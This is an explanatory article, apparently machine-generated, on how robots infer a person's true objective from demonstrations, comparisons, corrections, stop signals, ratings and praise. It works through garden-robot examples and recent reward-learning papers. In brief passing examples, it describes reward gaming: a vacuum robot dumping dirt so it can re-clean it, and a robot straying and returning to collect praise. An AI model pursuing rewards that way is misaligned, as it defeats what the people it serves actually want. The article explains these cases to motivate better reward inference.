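# Human corrections, comparisons, commands and written reward functions as evidence about a robot's true objective

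## Inferring an objective from what people choose

A robot that plans its own movements needs a way to rank them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that act over time, a reward function assigns a number to what the robot does, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the highest total. A designer normally writes this function. That is easy for Go, where the program should win, but few tasks in a kitchen or on a road have such a clear score. People know roughly what they want from these tasks but have great trouble putting it into numbers. Since the late 1990s, researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a robot infer the numbers from human behaviour, such as the routes people drive, the pushes they give a robot's arm or the moment they reach for its off switch. The robot never observes the objective itself, so it uses this behaviour as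 evidence.

A few terms recur throughout the subject. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a robot passes through in one run. Features are measured properties of a trajectory, such as its length or its closest distance to a person, and weights are the numbers that fix how much each feature counts. In the simplest and most common form, the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum:

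r(ξ) = w₁·φ₁(ξ) + w₂·φ₂(ξ) + …

where the φs are the features and the ws are the weights. Recent work still uses this form. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, the reward is the same sum, except that later steps count for less than earlier ones.

A delivery robot in a garden can take two routes to the gate. Route A takes four steps along a dirt path, and route B takes two steps across the grass. The features are the number of dirt steps and the number of grass steps, and each dirt step has a weight of −1 because it takes time. If a grass step has a weight of −3, route A is worth −4 and route B is worth −6, so the robot should keep to the path. If a grass step has the same weight as a dirt step, route B is worth −2 and the robot should cut across. The better route therefore depends on the weight of a grass step, but the garden's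 owner has probably never put a number on how much she minds wheel marks on her lawn.

The true objective, or true reward, is the reward function that captures what a person wants. The written reward is the one a designer gives the robot. The two can differ. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for each piece of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Driving is the standard example of a task with too many considerations to balance by hand. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) lists distance to other cars, the speed limit and arrival at the destination among the features that a self-driving car must trade off. Nobody has a ready answer to how many seconds of delay an extra metre of distance is worth, but a person who could not write down such weights can usually still drive the car.

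### Demonstrations came first

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from that observation. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from a given reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of what it does and senses in a variety of circumstances and a model of its environment.

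Copying a person's behaviour only works in situations that the demonstrator has faced. A robot that copies the owner of the garden learns to take route A, while a robot that infers her grass weight can also decide what to do in a different garden, where the path makes a detour of ten steps. Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function is the most compact and transferable description of a task. When the environment changes, the robot can compute new behaviour from the old reward.

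Behaviour does not identify a single reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000, and the abstract of their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names this ambiguity as the key issue. Any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour is optimal, so this reward fits whatever the demonstrator did. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that separates the demonstrated behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoided the difficulty by assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It gave an algorithm whose behaviour scores close to the expert's on the expert's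 own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. That is enough for a robot that only has to do what the expert did. It may not be enough if the robot will later work somewhere else, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir concluded instead that when several rewards fit the expert's behaviour, the robot should keep all of them and assign each a probability. They illustrate this with a four-state problem in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The expert might value the first state and be trying to return to it, or might value one of the other two, and would behave the same way in all three cases.

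Ramachandran and Amir's method is Bayesian. The robot starts with a prior, its probabilities over possible reward functions before it sees any evidence. It then treats each of the expert's actions as evidence and updates these probabilities to get a posterior. The designer can build background knowledge into the prior. They suggest a prior under which most states have low reward and a few have high reward for a task with a goal, and a uniform prior if the designer has no background knowledge.

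To update its prior over rewards, the robot needs to know how probable the expert's actions would be under each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir make the probability of an action proportional to exp(α·Q), where Q is the total reward that follows if the expert takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. A larger α means the robot has more confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The expert can therefore make mistakes without ruining the inference, unlike in earlier methods that assumed the demonstrated behaviour was optimal. In tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards with clearly smaller errors than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the behaviour computed from those rewards lost less reward. The experts in these tests were programs that the researchers had deliberately kept from becoming optimal. The tests are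 good evidence that the method tolerates that kind of imperfection, but they provide no evidence about people.

Work with data from people soon followed. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presented a probabilistic model of whole sequences of decisions. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same group, applied this approach to the route preferences of more than 25 taxi drivers over more than 100,000 miles. It tested how well the resulting model inferred a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip.

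### From demonstrations to everything else

Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task. Most adults can drive a car, but most would struggle to move a robot arm with seven joints through a graceful curve, even though they can tell a graceful curve from a clumsy one. So researchers began to ask people which of two trajectories they preferred. Others noticed that people also reveal their preferences without being asked. A person who pushes a robot's arm away from a vase wants the robot to move differently, presumably in future movements as well as this one. If she hits the off switch in a panic, the robot must have been about to do something very bad. Milli's example of a less direct signal is a row of shoes by the front door. Someone must have lined them up, so a robot that finds them that way can infer that someone cares about the arrangement.

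By 2020 the list also included spoken instructions, praise and scolding, rankings, numerical ratings and improved versions of the robot's own trajectory. It also included the written reward function, which a robot can treat as evidence about the true objective rather than as the objective itself, an approach called inverse reward design. Each kind of evidence had come with its own mathematics. Some methods turned the evidence into constraints, some turned it into probabilities, and some changed the robot's immediate behavior without the robot learning anything for later.

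Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that interpreting nearly all of these signals is the same problem. A person who gives any of them has chosen one option from a set, and her choice is approximately the best one for the true reward. They call this a reward-rational choice, and an implicit one when nobody laid the options out for her. The proposal has since become widely accepted. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human feedback, calls the underlying assumption about people the standard model of human decision-making.

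### The choice set and the grounding

To apply the model to some piece of behaviour, a researcher has to supply two things.

The model needs a choice set, meaning the options from which the person chose. In a comparison, these are the two trajectories she was shown. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories she could have demonstrated. Nobody could show her all of those, so the model assumes that she searches through them herself. The researcher therefore has to guess what she was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference.

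The grounding is a rule that maps each option to the robot trajectory it stands for. It is needed because rewards are defined on trajectories, and much of what people do is not a trajectory. The sentence "Do not go over the water", for example, has no reward until someone specifies which trajectories it describes. When an option stands for many trajectories, the grounding is a probability distribution over them, and the option's reward is the average reward under that distribution.

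| Behaviour | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself |
| Correction (a push on the arm) | Every change of position that the person could have made | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly so that it passes through the new position |
| Stop | Press the off switch, or do nothing | Press: the trajectory up to that moment, then standing still. Do nothing: the robot's trajectory as planned |
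| Command | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories that fit the instruction, each equally likely |
| Written reward | Every reward function that the designer might have written | The trajectories that the robot takes in the training environment when it optimises that function |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | Praise: what the robot did. Punish: what the person had expected it to do |
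| State of the room | Every state in which the robot might have found the room | All past human behaviour that would have left the room in that state, each history equally likely |

Some rows fit less naturally than others, and Jeon and colleagues say they had to modify the original methods slightly for stops, praise and the state of the room. The row for stops arguably shows the value of the approach best, because it draws information about the objective from a switch press that looks like a mere command. The person could have let the robot carry on, so pressing the switch is a choice between two trajectories. The robot learns that standing still from that moment on was better than what it was about to do.

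### The formula

With a choice set C and a grounding ψ in hand, the model gives the probability that a person whose true reward is r chooses the option c:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C, so that the probabilities add up to one. If an option stands for a distribution of trajectories, its average reward replaces r(ψ(c)). This is the Boltzmann distribution, and a person who chooses this way is called "Boltzmann-rational". Better options are exponentially more likely than worse ones, and no option has zero probability.

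The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 the rewards have no effect and she picks at random. As β grows, she becomes more likely to pick the best option. Ramachandran and Amir's α does the same for single actions instead of whole trajectories.

The robot wants to go the other way, from her choice to her reward, and Bayes' rule does the reversal:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Z

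Here P(r) is the prior, P(r | c) is the posterior, and Z is the number that makes the posterior sum to one. The robot multiplies each candidate reward's prior probability by the probability of the choice under that reward, then rescales the results.

### A worked example

In the garden example, suppose the robot knows that a dirt step has a weight of −1 and thinks the true grass weight is either −3 or −1, with equal probability. It watches the owner take route A to the gate. The choice set contains the two routes, each route stands for itself, and β is 1.

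If the grass weight is −3, route A is worth −4 and route B is worth −6. The probability that she picks A is

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88.

If the grass weight is −1, route B is worth −2, and the probability that she picks A is

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.12.

Both candidates started at 0.50, so the posterior probability of −3 is

(0.50 × 0.88) / (0.50 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.12) = 0.88.

After seeing the owner walk to the gate once, the robot has gone from an even split to fairly strong confidence that she cares about her grass. It is not certain, because a person with a grass weight of −1 would also take the dirt path about one time in eight.

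The strength of the conclusion depends on β. With β = 0.5, the same walk raises the probability of −3 to only 0.73, and with β = 2 it raises it to 0.98. With β = 0, the probability stays at 0.50, because random choices reveal nothing about her objective. With β back at 1, a second walk along route A would also raise the probability to 0.98. If she crossed the grass on the second walk instead, the two observations would cancel exactly and the probability would return to 0.50.

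Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot that maximizes expected reward can plan as if the true reward were the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Before the walk, the average grass weight was −2, so route B was worth −4 on average, the same as route A, and the robot had no reason to prefer either. After the walk, the average is −2.76, so route B is worth −5.52 and the robot keeps to the path. The robot can also use the new average elsewhere. If the path made a detour of six steps, worth −6, the robot would cross the grass, although it has never seen the owner do so.

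### When a choice becomes a constraint

As β goes to infinity, the person never makes a mistake. The only choices with any appreciable probability are the best ones, and the robot can drop the exponentials and reason with inequalities. Her choice c then means that

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every option c′ in the choice set.

In the garden, she chose route A, so −4 is at least twice the grass weight. The grass weight is therefore −2 or lower, which rules out the candidate −1.

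When the reward is a weighted sum, each possible setting of the weights is a point in space, and each inequality rules out all the points on one side of a flat plane. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. The three weights concern walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. A comparison between two trajectories, one of which crosses the rug, rules out all the rewards under which crossing the rug is good. It doesn't constrain the goal weight, because both trajectories end at the goal. A demonstration rules out more rewards because its choice set also contains trajectories that never reach the goal and trajectories that clip the edge of the rug, all of which the person passed over.

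Many older methods use constraints of this kind. These methods are simple and fast but brittle. Suppose the owner takes the dirt path on Monday and cuts across the grass on Tuesday because she is late. The first choice requires a grass weight of −2 or lower, and the second requires −2 or higher. Together they rule out both candidates and leave only −2, which would mean that she does not care which way she goes. With a finite β, the robot instead treats one of the two walks as probably a lapse and waits for more evidence.

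The probabilistic version takes more computation because its denominator sums over the whole choice set, which for a demonstration is every possible trajectory. The choice set may even be infinite, which is why *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes many of the model's formulas as not directly applicable in general. In practice, researchers approximate by sampling a manageable number of trajectories, replacing the sum with a simpler function near the demonstrated trajectory, or finding the single reward that makes the observed choices most probable instead of computing the full posterior. The last approach is common when the reward is a neural network, but it leaves the robot without an estimate of its uncertainty about the reward.

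### Why an exponential?

Jeon and colleagues offer a reason why the probability of a choice should depend on exp(β·r) and not on some other increasing function of the reward. They start from satisficing, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

The derivation turns this into a condition on averages. Let ε be the amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best option on average, so that

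expected reward of her choice = reward of the best option − ε.

Many patterns of choice satisfy this condition. To select one, Jeon and colleagues apply the principle of maximum entropy, a rule associated with the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the rule is to take the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the condition, because any other would add assumptions about the person. When the average is fixed, this distribution is always exponential, and here it is given by the Boltzmann formula. Each value of ε corresponds to exactly one value of β.

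A larger expected error means a lower β. In the garden, with a true grass weight of −3, the wrong route costs the owner 2 points. At β = 1 she takes it 12 per cent of the time, so ε is about 0.24. At β = 2 it is about 0.04. At β = 0 she takes each route half the time and ε is 1. Errors beyond that require a negative β, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse option, and the limit is the person who always does, with an ε equal to the full gap between best and worst. (The paper prints this maximum with its sign reversed.)

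The 2020 paper overstates this result when it describes satisficing and Boltzmann rationality as equivalent. Someone who settles for any option above a threshold behaves differently. If the owner were content with anything better than −5, she would take the dirt path every time, and if she were content with anything better than −7, she would not care which route she took. Neither pattern is a split of 88 to 12. In her thesis two years later, Milli drops the claim of equivalence and says only that the formula is the maximum-entropy distribution for a person whose choices fall short by ε on average. That is correct, but it is a statement about what to assume when one knows only ε, not a finding about how people choose.

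The derivation fixes β for one person with one known reward, but the robot does not know the reward and applies the same β to every candidate. This assumes that people become extremely reliable when the stakes are high. If the robot also considered a grass weight of −10, then at β = 1 the formula would predict that the owner steps on the lawn about once in nine million walks. A single absent-minded shortcut would therefore multiply the odds of −3 over −10 by about a million, and she would have to keep to the path about 110 times to offset it.

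*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) collects other justifications for the same formula from economics, psychology and information theory. The oldest in the survey comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959 and rests on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the odds between two options not depend on what else is available. Pitis's version also assumes that these odds depend only on the difference in reward. With three options, the odds of the first against the second, multiplied by the odds of the second against the third, must equal the odds of the first against the third. Adding two differences in reward must therefore multiply the odds, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options, so it does not single out the exponential form for comparisons, stops and praise, where the choice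 set has two.

The condition is also known to fail when options resemble each other. Pitis gives the example of a language model with eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases 91 per cent of the probability, although there are only two distinct responses. For a robot that infers rewards, this flaw makes the conclusion depend on how finely someone has listed the options. Suppose the garden robot's programmer notices a flower bed in the lawn and enters two grass routes, one to the left of it and one to the right, each two steps long. Nothing about the owner has changed, but her choice of the dirt path now counts as a choice against two alternatives, and the probability of a grass weight of −3 rises from 0.88 to 0.93. Economists deal with this by grouping similar options and applying the formula first to the groups and then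 within them. Pitis knows of no work that has done the same for learning from human preferences.

### What β can and cannot mean

The value of β depends on the scale of the reward, so it can't be looked up or estimated once and for all as a measure of how rational someone is. β and the reward only appear multiplied together in the formula, so if every weight doubles and β halves, all the probabilities stay the same. A person with weights of −1 and −3 and a β of 1 is indistinguishable from a person with weights of −2 and −6 and a β of 0.5. As Pitis points out, only the product can be inferred from choices, and any claim about the right value of β is meaningless until someone has fixed the scale of the reward.

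Most researchers fix both in advance. They usually use a single β for all feedback of a given kind, though *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying it from one judgement to the next, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less. In *MAVRL* (2026), a study of learning from several types of feedback, the simulated people who compare trajectory segments have a β of 5 and follow the formula exactly, because the researchers used it to generate their answers. Simulations like this are common in the field and are a reasonable way to check that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they cannot show that the assumptions hold for people.

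A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the 2020 paper, raised this point. The reviewer wrote that the entire inference rests on the choice formula, so it would be useful to know how well the formula fits human choices in experiments and how sensitive the results are to a wrong β. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by derivation and by its wide use in psychology and economics, but report no test of it against human data. They acknowledge that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

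## Comparisons, ratings and praise

The garden robot need not wait for its owner to walk to the gate. It can show her two routes and ask which one she prefers. This is the simplest case of the choice formula, because the choice set has only two members and she has seen both of them. If r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards of the two trajectories, the probability that she picks the first is

P(first) = exp(β·r₁) / (exp(β·r₁) + exp(β·r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r₁ − r₂)))

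Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of paired comparisons, now called the Bradley-Terry model, in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. Suppose the robot knows neither the weight d of a dirt step nor the weight g of a grass step. Route A is worth 4d and route B is worth 2g. If the owner prefers A and never makes mistakes, then 4d ≥ 2g. On a graph with d and g as the axes, the boundary of this constraint is a straight line through the origin. With more features it is a plane through the origin, which is why Jeon and colleagues describe a comparison as cutting the space of rewards in half. With a finite β the cut is soft. Before rescaling, her answer multiplies the probability of weights near the line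 by about one half and that of weights far on the wrong side by almost zero.

The same geometry explains why the comparison in the room with the rug could not constrain the goal weight. If the garden robot has a third feature, reaching the gate, with weight G, then route A is worth 4d + G and route B is worth 2g + G, so the difference is still 4d − 2g. The robot therefore can't learn from comparisons between routes to the gate whether reaching it is worth 5 points, 500 or nothing. To learn that, it has to offer her a trajectory that doesn't reach the gate, such as staying in the shed, which is worth 0. If she prefers route A to staying in the shed and a dirt step is worth −1 point, G must be at least 4.

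### Choosing the question

If the dirt weight d is −1, a choice between n steps of dirt and two steps of grass tests whether the grass weight is below −n/2. With four steps of dirt the threshold is −2, and with six it is −3. The robot can narrow down the grass weight by raising or lowering n after each answer. A question about 40 steps of dirt would waste the owner's time, since almost anyone would cross the grass.

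*Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) learns the weights of a reward function by asking a person to compare two trajectories. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability of that answer under those weights, which lowers the total probability. It then rescales the distribution. The drop in the total before rescaling is called the volume removed, and the program looks for the question whose answer should remove the most. It generates both trajectories from scratch, and they obey the vehicle's dynamics and include other moving agents. In a driving domain, the method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate their own trajectories.

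Maximising the volume removed turned out to be the wrong way to choose questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the best possible question by this measure offers the same trajectory twice. Both answers are equally likely under every candidate reward, so either one halves all the probabilities and removes half the volume but teaches the robot nothing. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the search tended to settle on some other question before finding this one. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer. For example, a robot learning how fast to move, and considering anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

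Bıyık and colleagues maximise information gain instead:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about it, averaged over the candidate rewards

A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds easy. Here is how the two measures rank three questions in the garden, with grass weights of −3 and −1 equally likely, d = −1 and β = 1:

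| Question | Volume removed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Route A or an identical copy of route A | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Four dirt steps or two grass steps | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Eight dirt steps or four grass steps | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |

The three questions score equally on volume removal, but the longer routes score higher on information gain because they double the difference in reward, which makes the person less likely to answer wrongly. Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal, and the robot can also use it to decide when to stop. If each question carries a penalty, the robot should stop as soon as no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. In simulations and in a study with a Fetch robot, a mobile manipulator with one arm, users reported that questions chosen by information gain were easier, and the robot learned faster.

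Asking one question at a time is slow because the robot has to update its posterior and search for a new question after every answer. It can prepare several questions at once, but *APReL* (2021), which introduces a software library for this kind of learning, notes that the highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) addresses this with determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour sets whose members differ. The questions in the resulting batches are more varied but individually somewhat less informative.

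### Comparisons without features

All of this assumes that someone has already named the features. Also in 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed that requirement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that assigns a reward to each step, and trained it to make the observed human answers as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. While the agent practises to score well on the current reward network, the program picks pairs of clips from this practice for a person to compare, and the network adjusts to her answers.

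The clips last one to two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. Each experiment with real people, including those on Atari games, took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The agents learned most of the tasks without observing the true reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward function.

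Christiano and colleagues chose their questions more crudely than Sadigh's group. They trained several reward networks on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this selection made the results worse. They also changed the formula to assume that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the right answer is. This limits the damage from a slip like the absent-minded shortcut across the lawn. Every answer now has a probability between 5 and 95 per cent, so a single answer can shift the odds between two candidate rewards by a factor of at most 19, instead of about a million.

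### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

Short clips let people make comparisons quickly, but a clip can end before the consequences of what it shows. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. If people add up the reward within each clip, they should prefer the first, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and nothing bad has happened yet in the first. The researchers expect most people to prefer the second.

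They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

The sum runs over the steps in the clip. V*(s) is the highest total reward the robot can expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in s and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal clip has zero regret. The probability of a preference still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the negative of the regret replacing the summed reward.

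Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in a second clip it takes two steps away. The summed reward is −2 in both, so a person who compares sums should choose at random. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because in the second clip the robot has wasted two steps and will need two more to undo them. With β = 1, a person who compares regret picks the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

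Knox and colleagues also ask which kind of answer would be more useful to the robot, regardless of how people actually answer. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, the robot can always recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one if the answers are generated by regret, but not always if they are generated by summed reward. Their most practical counterexample resembles the problem with the gate. Adding 2 points to the reward of every step means that each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the probability of each answer doesn't change. But the robot now gets more reward by never reaching the goal, because reaching it ends the run. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments.

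In another counterexample, the robot can do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. A person who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning above doing nothing and doing nothing above losing, so her answers are the same in both cases. If she sometimes made mistakes, their frequency would help distinguish the cases, because it would show how much better one outcome is than another. If she instead judges the decision, she prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and doing nothing when it is 9, whatever outcome the clip shows.

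The dispute matters less for whole trajectories. When two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the two models make identical predictions. The owner's choice between routes A and B meets these conditions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses comparisons to correct a written reward, compares whole trajectories partly for this reason. However, this makes it harder for the robot to infer which part of a long trajectory the person liked.

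### The evidence from human subjects

To see how people answer, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The subjects learned to drive a delivery van around a grid where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or been inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

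Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. The regret model gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for the summed-reward model and 50 per cent for a coin toss (the average negative logarithms of the probabilities were 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). Subjects could also answer "same", which pulls both models' figures towards 50, but neither model was good at predicting individual answers. More convincing evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where the subjects' answers still depended on how much better or worse the van's prospects had become by the end of the clip.

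When training sets were small, rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the summed-reward model. With large training sets, both models did well. The comparison if anything favours the summed-reward model, because the researchers collected a second batch of clips solely to help it. Without those clips, the summed-reward model led to driving worse than random.

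This is good evidence against summed reward, but weaker evidence for regret in particular. Nothing in the van's world happened by chance, and in such a world regret ranks two clips with the same start exactly as a simpler measure does, which is how much the expected total improved between the start and end of the clip. The two rankings can differ only when chance affects the outcome. For example, a winning lottery ticket greatly improves the buyer's prospects, even though buying it was a poor decision. The 2022 study doesn't show whether people would prefer the clip with the winning ticket.

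Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues returned to the question in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), where they tried to change how people answer without changing what they want. In one experiment, they showed either the summed reward or the regret beside each clip. With about 40 subjects in each group, the answers moved significantly towards the number shown. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two numbers, with 10 subjects per group, and this also shifted their answers. When the subjects then moved to a new game, training in summed reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not. However, untrained subjects' answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of subjects trained in summed reward fitted the summed-reward model.

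The easiest thing to change was the wording of the question. When nine subjects were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", their answers moved slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers, perhaps because people's answers already fit regret closely. A final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that luck mattered. Neither the question about decision-making nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved answers significantly towards the intended model. With 10 subjects per group, these results leave the lottery problem open.

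The second study is not an independent replication, since the two share several researchers and use nearly the same game. Both also taught the subjects the reward function in advance, and someone who has just learned that a sheep costs 50 dollars may answer differently from the owner of a real lawn. The results on wording are still directly relevant to the robot. If the same person answers a question about outcomes differently from a question about decisions, its inference should account for which one it asked.

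Other researchers doubt that people can compute regret, since it requires knowing the best action in every state. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that a person adds the reward she sees in a clip to the reward she believes will follow, and that her beliefs may be wrong. The paper shows that an agent can still infer her goals from her choices. *SP3O* (2026) takes another middle position and assumes only that the person understands how the world responds to the behaviour she is watching. She may learn some of this from the clips.

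### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

The SP3O paper, from August 2026, still describes summed reward as the assumption behind most work on learning from comparisons, but several recent methods have dropped the reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) made this possible by combining the regret model with a training method that uses an action's log-probability to represent how good the action is compared with the best one. The robot can then learn what to do directly from the comparisons, as in supervised learning, without a reward network or reinforcement learning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method, and SP3O also learns behaviour without a reward model.

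This saves a lot of computation, but the robot then has the same weakness as one that copies demonstrations, because it has no grass weight to plan with in a different garden. It also has no posterior to represent its uncertainty about the reward. Methods that need one still infer rewards. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, uses the Bradley-Terry formula with summed reward and keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, which it updates from both ratings and comparisons.

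### Ratings

A rating concerns a single trajectory. It is tempting to treat a score of 4 out of 5 as a measurement of the reward, but nothing guarantees that the step from 2 to 3 means as much to the person as the step from 4 to 5. *MAVRL* therefore treats ratings as ordered categories. The person forms a noisy impression of how good the trajectory was, and a series of cutpoints divides the possible impressions into ratings. The probability that she gives a trajectory of reward R the rating k is

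P(k) = F(cₖ − R) − F(cₖ₋₁ − R), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here cₖ₋₁ and cₖ are the cutpoints below and above rating k. The lowest rating has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper limit. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced.

Suppose the garden's owner rates routes as bad, acceptable or good, with cutpoints at −5 and −3. The robot crosses the grass by route B, which is worth −6 if the grass weight is −3 and −2 if it is −1. The probability that the grass weight is −3 rises from 0.50 to 0.94 if she calls the route bad, and falls to 0.06 if she calls it good. If she calls it acceptable, the probability stays at 0.50, because −6 and −2 are equally far outside the acceptable range.

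These conclusions depend on the cutpoints. If she had been a more lenient judge, with cutpoints at −7 and −5, "acceptable" would have raised the probability of −3 to 0.92. A rating places one trajectory on an absolute scale, so it can in principle provide information that a comparison between two successful routes can't, such as the worth of reaching the gate. But the robot has to know her cutpoints. If it must learn both the cutpoints and the worth of the gate from ratings of successful routes, it can't tell whether she is lenient or the gate is valuable.

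### Praise, blame and facial reactions

Many systems have treated "good robot" and "bad robot" as a two-category rating scale, with values of +1 and −1. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a common practice called reward shaping, which adds the person's scores to the task reward. Some of the systems in the survey use the person's feedback as the only reward.

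This misreads what people mean by praise. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues argued that people praise and blame a learner relative to what they have come to expect of it. Jeon and colleagues write this as a choice between two trajectories, the one the robot took and the one the person expected:

P(praise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(taken) − r(expected))))

Suppose the true grass weight is −3 and the robot has always cut across the lawn. The first time it keeps to the path, it gets a reward of −4 when the owner expected −6, so at β = 1 she praises it with probability 0.88. A few weeks later she expects it to take the path, and the probability of praise for the same behavior falls to 0.50. If the robot treats praise as +1 and blame as −1, the average reward for the path drops from 0.76 to 0. The robot would conclude that the path had become worse, although only the owner's expectation has changed.

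Raw praise can also reward a robot for repeatedly making and correcting the same mistake. Suppose the owner says nothing when the robot strays onto the lawn and praises it when it returns to the path. A robot that adds up praise earns a point for each return, so it would do better by straying and returning all day than by reaching the gate. If it instead interprets her praise relative to expectation, it learns only that returning was better than staying on the lawn, which gives it no reason to stray again. An action's advantage is the difference between what it achieves and what the robot's usual behaviour would have achieved from the same state. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list a navigation study that interprets criticism in this way. Regret is a similar measure, but it compares the action with the best available behaviour instead of the usual one.

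Praise always comes after the action, so it may refer to the last step or to everything the robot has done in the past minute. Live feedback also requires a person to be present for as long as the robot practises. In some earlier systems, including MacGlashan's, the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues judged this infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of practice. A separate reward network lets the robot keep learning when nobody is watching.

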